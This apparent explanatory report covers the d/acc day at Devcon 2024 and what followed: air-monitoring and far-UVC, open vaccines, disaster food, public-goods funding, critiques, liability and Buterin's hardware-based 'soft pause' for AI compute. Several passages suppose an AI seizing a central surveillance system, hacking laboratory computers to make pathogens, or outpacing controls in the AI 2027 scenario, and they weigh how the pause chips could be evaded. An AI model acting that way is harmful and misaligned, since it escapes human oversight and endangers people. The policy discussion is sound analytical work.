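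Scientists at Washington University in St. Louis had already adapted a sensor from Alzheimer's research to detect the coronavirus in air. A pump draws in about 1,000 litres of air a minute and spins it, throwing particles into a thin film of liquid. The liquid then passes over an electrode coated with small antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein. A voltage oxidises part of the protein, producing a current that indicates the virus is present. The team reported in 2023 that a test took about five minutes and detected the virus in 77 to 83 per cent of the samples that contained it.

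Frequent testing can produce regular false alarms even when errors are rare. A classroom monitor that runs every five minutes for eight hours does 96 tests, so if one test in a hundred wrongly reports a virus, there will be about one false alarm a day. Requiring two positive results in a row would cut this to about one every hundred school days if the errors are independent, but a contaminated electrode would give the same wrong result repeatedly. A room monitor also cannot show who is infected, so a breath test is more useful for deciding who should stay at home. But a school can respond to a positive air test by turning up the ventilation, so an occasional false alarm does little harm.

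Louis Goessling had fifteen minutes for the next talk, on how to bring clean air to more places. Devcon's *Scaling Clean Air* (2024) does not specify a method. Ventilation and filters are the established methods, and the most promising new one is far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs. Justen's *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* gives its wavelengths as 200 to 235 nanometres. Older germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can hurt skin and eyes, so installers point them at the air near the ceiling. Far-UVC barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so it can shine through a whole room while people are in it.

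In a 2022 experiment described in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, the light reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 per cent. A simple model shows how large an effect this is. If germs enter a room at a steady rate, their concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the speed at which ventilation and light remove them:

share remaining = a / (a + u)

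Here a is the number of times an hour that ventilation replaces the air, and u is the number of extra air changes an hour that would have the same effect as the light. If a is 3 and 1.6 per cent of the bacteria remain, u is about 184, far more than any ordinary ventilation system could provide. By the same formula, a light equivalent to 27 extra air changes an hour would remove 90 per cent of the bacteria, so weaker and cheaper lamps might provide most of the benefit.

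The experiment measured bacteria in the air, not illness. The light has little time to act on germs that pass between people at the same table, and lamps in an office don't protect workers who catch a virus at home. Trials in real buildings could show how many infections the lamps prevent, but they have been hard to arrange. Several lamp makers have been close to bankruptcy, and some of their products emit less light than advertised. The lamps also create ozone, an irritant that may need a separate filter.

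An open design helps with the supply problem because another manufacturer can keep making the lamp if the first manufacturer fails. In June 2025, the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) certified such a design from the OSLUV Project. OSHWA's *Open Luminaire* (2025) describes a 222-nanometre lamp whose plans and software are public. Its licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes.

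Buterin has compared clean air to the clean water that stopped cholera, according to The Defiant. The health argument is sound, but a city can treat its water at a few plants and pipe it to everybody, while air needs treatment building by building. That suits Buterin's wish to avoid central control, but it leaves thousands of owners to decide whether to pay.

### An open-source vaccine

Sankaran, a computer scientist, founded the Indian company PopVax. In *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, Sankaran (2024) argued that large drug companies have too little interest in vaccines against hepatitis C, tuberculosis and Strep A, a bacterium that causes throat infections and rheumatic heart disease. He added that even if such vaccines existed, many people might not trust them. In response, PopVax set out to develop them cheaply in India and with much greater transparency.

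The company's first candidate to be tested in people is a Covid-19 vaccine, PVX-001. It combines two existing approaches. One uses virus-like particles, tiny protein balls that carry many copies of a viral protein but cannot cause infection. Gardasil, which protects against the virus that causes cervical cancer, is a vaccine of this type. The closely spaced copies pull together the receptors on an immune cell, which triggers a stronger response that often covers more variants. The particles are difficult to make, and *PopVax Goes Clinical* (Sankaran, 2026) reports that Gardasil 9 can take four years to manufacture.

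PVX-001 moves this difficult step into the body. Its active ingredient is messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. Fat droplets carry the mRNA into cells, which use it to make a protein that assembles itself into particles. The particles display an engineered version of the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. PopVax can make the mRNA in a day and complete the whole production process in a week. To target a new variant, it changes the mRNA sequence but not the process.

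In mice, an early version of the design produced more than 50 times as many neutralising antibodies as the same dose of mRNA for the viral protein alone, and more than 20 times as many as the same dose with the sequence of an approved first-generation vaccine. It worked against three variants that the approved sequence did not neutralise well at that dose, including the first Omicron strain. These are the company's own results. Mice often respond better than people, and most people have now had Covid or a vaccine, so a new dose may add much less to their immunity.

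Two volunteers in Melbourne received the first human doses on 31 August 2026. The trial will include 36 healthy adults and mainly tests safety, though it will also measure antibodies against several variants. By 6 October, 14 people had received the vaccine, and Sankaran reported no serious adverse events. This result is encouraging but rules out only common harms. If a vaccine seriously harmed 19 per cent of recipients, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases among 14 people. Among 36 people, the chance would be about the same for a vaccine that seriously harmed 8 per cent. Finding rare side effects takes thousands of volunteers, as does showing that a vaccine prevents disease.

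The timetable for PopVax's other vaccines has become less ambitious. In March 2026 Sankaran said that candidates for hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and malaria would all reach clinical trials by the following year, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. In October he gave a timetable of two years for a list that included rabies but did not mention malaria.

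PopVax plans to make PVX-001 open source after the first trial. Other manufacturers could then copy or improve it, and outside scientists could check the design. Manufacturers would still need the equipment to make mRNA and the fat droplets, and regulators would want evidence that each factory's version was safe. Publishing the design probably wouldn't remove the most expensive barrier to wider production.

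### Checking what is in the vial

Phillip Buckhaults, a cancer geneticist at the University of South Carolina, argued in his abstract for *What's In Your Dose?* (2024) that tests and vaccines work better in a pandemic when the public trusts them, and that verification methods could increase that trust. He did not mention a particular vaccine, but he had become known a year earlier for a disputed claim about one.

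Manufacturers copy mRNA from a DNA template, which they then break down and remove. Regulators allow a very small residue. According to Demasi's *An interview with Buckhaults about DNA contamination in covid vaccines*, when another scientist, Kevin McKernan, reported DNA in vials of Covid vaccine, Buckhaults at first dismissed the finding as "conspiracy" and ran his own tests to disprove it. He found billions of small DNA fragments in Pfizer's vaccine.

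Buckhaults (2023) told a South Carolina Senate committee that this DNA could be causing some rare deaths from cardiac arrest. His slides also stated that it "can and likely will" insert itself into the DNA of cells that take it up, and described a theoretical risk of cancer. The Australian news agency AAP later reported that Buckhaults considered the risk only theoretical, which is milder than the slides. AAP also reported that experts and health bodies had found no evidence linking residual DNA to harm. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise said in December 2023 that it had identified no safety concerns related to residual DNA after more than a billion doses of mRNA vaccine.

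Other laboratories can repeat a measurement of the DNA in a vial. To show that the DNA causes harm, researchers would need further evidence, such as vaccine DNA inserted into patients' cells or more illness among people whose doses contained more of it. Routine tests by independent laboratories, with published methods and limits, could settle disputes about DNA content before they become political. The tests would do less to settle disputes about harm, and a bare count of "billions of fragments" could frighten people even when the DNA's total weight is within the legal limit.

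The other health talks were less closely related to outbreaks. Amy Proal spoke on viruses and chronic ageing, and Mary Lou Jepsen on a "silicon hospital" and a new way to make medical devices. That morning, Nathan Cheng had given a seven-minute talk on a plan to "solve aging". Proal's subject is the closest to Balvi's original purpose, since Buterin wanted its money to help explain and cure long Covid. Open medical technology is also part of his wider programme. In *d/acc* he lists open-source imaging tools among the year's achievements, alongside progress on vaccines and indoor air.

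### Food and aid after a disaster

In the evening, Yesh and David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), spoke about disasters that prevention fails to stop. In *Resilience to Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger and Yesh (2024) called the risk of nuclear war or an extreme pandemic "frighteningly high" and said that little work had gone into surviving either. They planned to cover foods that people could quickly produce in large amounts, backup satellite communications and a "resilience DAO". A DAO is an online organisation whose members make decisions together, usually by voting with digital tokens.

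Food is the central problem because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. Denkenberger has worked with Florian Jehn and others on one possible substitute, seaweed, which can still grow in tropical seas under a darkened sky. It also spreads quickly. A crop that doubled every two weeks would be about 4,000 times larger after 24 weeks, given enough rope, boats and workers. The researchers combined a climate model of a severe nuclear winter with a model of seaweed growth, and estimated that within about a year, farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of global demand for human food.

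People could not safely eat all of the seaweed, because it contains a lot of iodine. The researchers assumed that it would replace about 15 per cent of what people eat, and that the rest would go to animal feed and biofuel, freeing ordinary crops for people. For someone who needs 2,100 calories a day, 15 per cent is 315 calories, which is not enough to live on but could make existing food stores last longer. The estimate assumes that after a nuclear war countries would keep trading and ships would still have fuel, which may be the least certain part of the plan.

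Denkenberger has also considered what to do if industry stops. Foresight Institute's *Collapse Scenarios & Interventions* lists his proposals, which include growing crops that take nitrogen from the air in place of factory-made fertiliser, refitting ships to use wind, and using cows to pull railway carriages. For a pandemic, he favours preparing to produce masks, gloves, soap and disinfectant much faster. These preparations cost little compared with the losses they could prevent, but such plans are useful only if somebody tests them and enough people know about them before a disaster.

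Rev Miller spoke about the disaster already under way in Ukraine. In his abstract for *Crypto in Action*, Miller (2024) promised examples of cryptocurrency supporting energy, housing, food distribution and communication there. According to Devcon's *Crypto in Action*, he had co-founded a non-profit in Ukraine that raised more than $10 million and helped over 400,000 people. That is roughly $25 a person, enough for emergency supplies.

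By March 2023, donors had sent hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency to support Ukraine's war effort, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the role of crypto is huge in the Ukraine war* (2023). They could send it without waiting for banks to process transfers into a war zone, a feature that people trying to evade sanctions also value. But cryptocurrency moves only money. Somebody outside the war still has to make the generators and grow the food, and the recipient needs a working phone and a seller who accepts cryptocurrency. Ukraine had undamaged neighbours to supply it, but survivors of a global nuclear war might not.

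## Objections to d/acc, reception of the day and later d/acc days

### Who pays for shared defences

Many of the defences that speakers presented in Bangkok are public goods, which tend to be underfunded because people benefit whether or not they pay. An air filter in a railway station, for example, protects every passenger. Dourado (2024) wrote in the abstract of *The political economy of d/acc* that people have often provided public goods privately throughout history, and that the same methods might reduce the risks of AI without central control. Dourado is chief economist at the Abundance Institute, and his speaker biography describes him as on a "sacred quest" to speed up American economic growth. He returned in the evening for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a half-hour session with Buterin and Hanson.

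The abstract gives no example, but economists usually discuss the English lighthouse. It was long the textbook example of a public good, since a keeper cannot hide the light from a ship whose owner has not paid. In a 1974 article, however, the economist Ronald Coase showed that private investors had built and run many lighthouses. In 1820 they operated 22 of the 46 in England and Wales. The Crown gave them the right to charge tolls, which agents collected when ships came into port.

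This history supports Dourado only in part, because private money built the towers but the tolls relied on state authority. Advanced AI models run on chips from very few manufacturers, so a government could put a levy on each chip, much as tolls were collected at ports. It could spend the money on defence, but that would bring back the central control Dourado wanted to avoid. A lighthouse is also useful even if some captains ignore it, but safety from AI may require that nobody builds a particular system, and paying for defences cannot guarantee that.

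In Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, presents a contract that can fund public goods without a toll. Suppose ten tenants would each gain $150 from a ventilation system that costs $1,000. An organiser asks each for a pledge of $100, collects the money only if all ten pledge, and otherwise pays $5 to everyone who did. If the other nine pledge, a tenant gains $50 by joining and nothing by refusing. If somebody else refuses, a tenant who pledged still gets $5. Pledging is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. But this works because every pledge is decisive, which is plausible with ten tenants but impossible with the billions of people whom a defence against AI would protect.

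Buterin would rather improve the way communities hand out money. He writes in *d/acc* that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, so some open projects need continuing support. One scheme he has worked on, quadratic funding, sets a project's total by this rule:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation. A project with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while one with a single $100 donation receives only $100. A matching pool pays the difference between the donations and the total, as far as its funds allow. Because the rule favors projects with many donors, anyone who can pose as a hundred donors can exploit it, which is one reason to want proof of personhood. Buterin concedes that the scheme easily becomes a popularity contest and that obscure software on which other projects depend gets nothing.

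In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and decide which contributed more to a third, and by how much. The questions are kept small because people judge large totals badly. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Anyone can submit an AI model to extend the jurors' judgments to the rest of the network, and models that agree with the jurors get more weight. This may divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to supply it, and Balvi's money came from a windfall that nobody can plan to repeat.

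### Tools that help both sides

Better funding would not settle which technologies count as defence. At a d/acc day in Berkeley in March 2025, the computer scientist Dawn Song said that AI can help both attackers and defenders, and that her team expected it to help attackers more in the near term. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025), an attendee's account, also describes her proposed remedy, in which AI systems would write a program together with a precise statement of what it should do and a mathematical proof that it does so. Such a proof is an unusually clear case of defence, since an attacker gains little from learning that a kind of flaw is absent. However, the proof does not help if the statement leaves out something important.

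Benet, who had advised Buterin on the original essay, was doubtful about openness. He told the Berkeley audience that open development spreads power but also gives attackers very capable models. Despite his background in open-source software, he had "been mostly on the other side" on the most advanced AI, and he mentioned risks of extinction. He thought closed development was dangerous too, because a small group could exploit its lead. So even people close to d/acc disagree about whether its preference for decentralisation should extend to superintelligence.

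Buterin had offered a partial reply in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that a field that favours attackers is not fatal by itself, because defence in other fields can compensate. Cannons ended the age of castles, yet it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago. This argument is persuasive where several defences address the same threat, but secure computers, for example, do not stop a biological virus that is already spreading.

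Another objection is that people may not keep to d/acc. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that d/acc needs followers who build only technologies that meet its criteria and who give social approval to others for doing the same. To last, that culture would have to outlive its current followers, as religions, markets and democracy have outlived their founders. The post questions whether it could still govern what people build in 2200, because incentives often shape culture, though for AI the problem may arise much sooner.

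### Whether defences would arrive in time

Buterin thinks the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from the AI safety community. Its critics argue that people have time to build good defences if strong AI is half a century away, but that if AI with general human abilities is three years away and superintelligence another three, they must also slow down dangerous work, through regulation that powerful people will dislike. Buterin admits that he had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

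The argument became more specific in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, developers build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 either utopia or everyone's death follows. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that the scenario lets the leading AI improve rapidly while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. Defenders would have advanced AI too, even if it were somewhat behind. Buterin wanted defenders to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", since a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people. His hopes therefore depend on local authorities keeping control of physical security, including protection against drones and germs.

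Readers on LessWrong were sceptical in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. One asked why such defences had not already been built, given that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in protection. Another argued that France would need more than a power grid that a superintelligence could not hack, because it would also have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Kokotajlo did agree that longer timelines would leave room for more defensive technology, according to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

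The answer probably differs between fields. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, so defenders with good AI might keep pace with attackers who have slightly better AI. AI can also speed up the design of air filters, but thousands of landlords still have to buy and install them, which takes years. Buterin's objection to the scenario is sound, but it applies best to defences that need the least physical construction.

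### Liability and a pause button

Buterin discussed regulation in January 2025, a few months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin did not think the bill threatened open-source software, but he thought it was too closely tied to how AI was developed at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for $6 million, and newer models shifted costs from training to use. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces from regulation, and he considered those forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

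The first measure Buterin supports is liability, which lets people sue over harm an AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does. A company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes will prefer a tool that keeps checking what its owner wants over an agent that acts for months on its own. Many users are anonymous or could not pay for a disaster, so he would also hold deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it, responsible, since both can influence how safe a model is. A common objection is that this would hurt open-source developers. Buterin replies that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway, and that it is reasonable to hold people more responsible when they keep control over what they build.

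His most original suggestion is to make owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI broke into a laboratory's computers and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would owe damages, so every laboratory would have a reason to improve its security. But the rule might lead small organisations that cannot afford good security to move everything to a few large cloud companies, which would concentrate the power that d/acc aims to spread.

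Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. A company worth $10 billion might sell a product with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. The threat of lawsuits would give it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, and nobody could enforce liability after human extinction.

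Buterin describes a "soft pause" for readers who think liability is too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit each industrial AI processor with a trusted chip that lets the processor run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every processor, so nobody could let a favoured company or army keep running alone. Inspectors would check machines at random. Consumer devices would be exempt, and the nuisance of going online every week for permission would discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

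Because all three signatures are required, any one body could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, even if hospitals had come to depend on them. The pause would also affect only processors that carry the chip. If those held 60 per cent of the world's computing power, the pause would remove only that 60 per cent, and replacing older machines would take years. Volunteers' home computers, like some of those that helped to train INTELLECT-2, would keep running. The chip's makers would also have to prove that the hardware does what they claim, a problem Kilbourn described in Bangkok.

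The scheme also depends on international bodies, which is in tension with d/acc's distrust of central authority. Buterin defends it on the grounds that it would bind everyone equally. He contrasts it with a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win the AI race and then impose limits on China. According to Coinlive, when a critic called a pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was daunting but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. He regards both liability and the pause as temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. A pause would gain time for defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

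By the end of 2025 the pause had become more prominent in Buterin's thinking. In December the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders* reports that Buterin thought it better to build the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent later, if the danger grew. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he stressed spreading computing power more widely. In January he had offered the pause as a fallback for people who found liability too weak, but by December it was his alternative to slowing AI immediately. His broader aims hardly changed. Erdscribe's summary of his views in early 2026 lists human freedom and avoiding catastrophe, and refers back to the four kinds of defence.

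### What people wrote about the day

Buterin was delighted with the Bangkok event. He wrote in *d/acc* that it brought together people from very different fields and got them interested in one another's work, which he considers much harder than inviting a varied list of speakers. He contrasted it with the long operas he had to sit through at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. He thought people in Bangkok were enjoying themselves. His impression is sincere, but he was an organiser and badly wanted the day to succeed.

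Few other people left a record of the day. Etherscan, which runs a search tool for Ethereum, covered the session in its account of the whole conference, which drew more than 12,500 people. The account summarised Buterin's opening talk, including his remarks on affordable housing and renewable energy as well as defence, but did not assess the day or describe the other speakers. *Devcon 2024 roundup* (cdrn, 2024), a favourable account of the conference by someone who helps to organise an Ethereum event in Melbourne, picks out talks on cryptography, passkeys and a cheap hardware wallet but does not mention the d/acc day. Because so many sessions ran at once, this omission is weak evidence of anything except that the day was easy to miss.

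The press mostly wrote about Buterin's essay two months later. Haig, in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, reported Buterin's belief that the values behind cryptocurrency can help steer technology towards benefiting humanity. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* misdates the day to October and the origin of d/acc to early 2024. It also quotes Buterin on "a more cohesive movement", a phrase that is not in the essay. People who study AI safety read the essay more carefully, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, recorded *d/acc* as one of its readings.

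### From Berkeley to Mumbai

Buterin took the format to several other cities in 2025. The Berkeley day on 13 March, co-hosted by a research centre at the university, was the closest to the original. cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) lists the same mixture of clean air, vaccines, Community Notes, cryptography and brain research, mostly in ten-minute talks. The next d/acc day, at the ETHTaipei conference, relied heavily on local speakers, among them Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The programme from d/acc Day, the series' organisers, lists names and times but no talk titles.

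The Singapore day followed on 30 September. d/acc Day (2025) lists urban farming and 3D-printed aids for disabled people on the agenda. The Buenos Aires day took place on 19 November during Devconnect, a week of Ethereum events. According to d/acc Day (2025), most of that day's morning sessions were about secure hardware and privacy.

| Day | Bangkok speakers who returned, besides Buterin | AI on the agenda |
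|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, November 2024 | – | Eight minutes on NeuroAI for safety; two short talks on decentralised AI |
| Berkeley, March 2025 | Baxter, Benet, Cirrito, Jepsen, niamh, Proal, Sankaran, Weisser | Half-hour panel on responsible, decentralised AI; ten minutes on safe, governable robots; talks on decentralised AI, the open AI economy and personal AI |
| Singapore, September 2025 | Cirrito, Haas | Ten minutes on open-source AI safety; talks on open models and deepfakes |
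| Buenos Aires, November 2025 | Haas, Kilbourn | No talk with AI safety in its title |

AI safety got more time at Berkeley and then less again. By the end of the year the series had shifted towards hardware such as phones, air monitors and chips. Kilbourn, who had asked in Bangkok whether anyone could trust a chip, presented an initiative in Buenos Aires to build sealed chip areas that require less trust. Buterin chaired a panel there on the difficulty of making hardware in the open. This work may matter for AI, although the titles do not mention AI, because the soft pause would need trustworthy chips. The Buenos Aires agenda did not cover who would sign the weekly permissions or how to persuade governments to take part.

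The next Devcon ran in Mumbai from 3 to 6 November 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Devcon 8 is coming to Mumbai, India in November 2026* (2025) had announced the dates the previous December. Volunteers held a small *d/acc Salon* before the conference to turn d/acc into priorities for India, and 24 people signed up. Devcon's closing page lists Buterin and Tang among ten highlighted speakers but does not mention a d/acc day.
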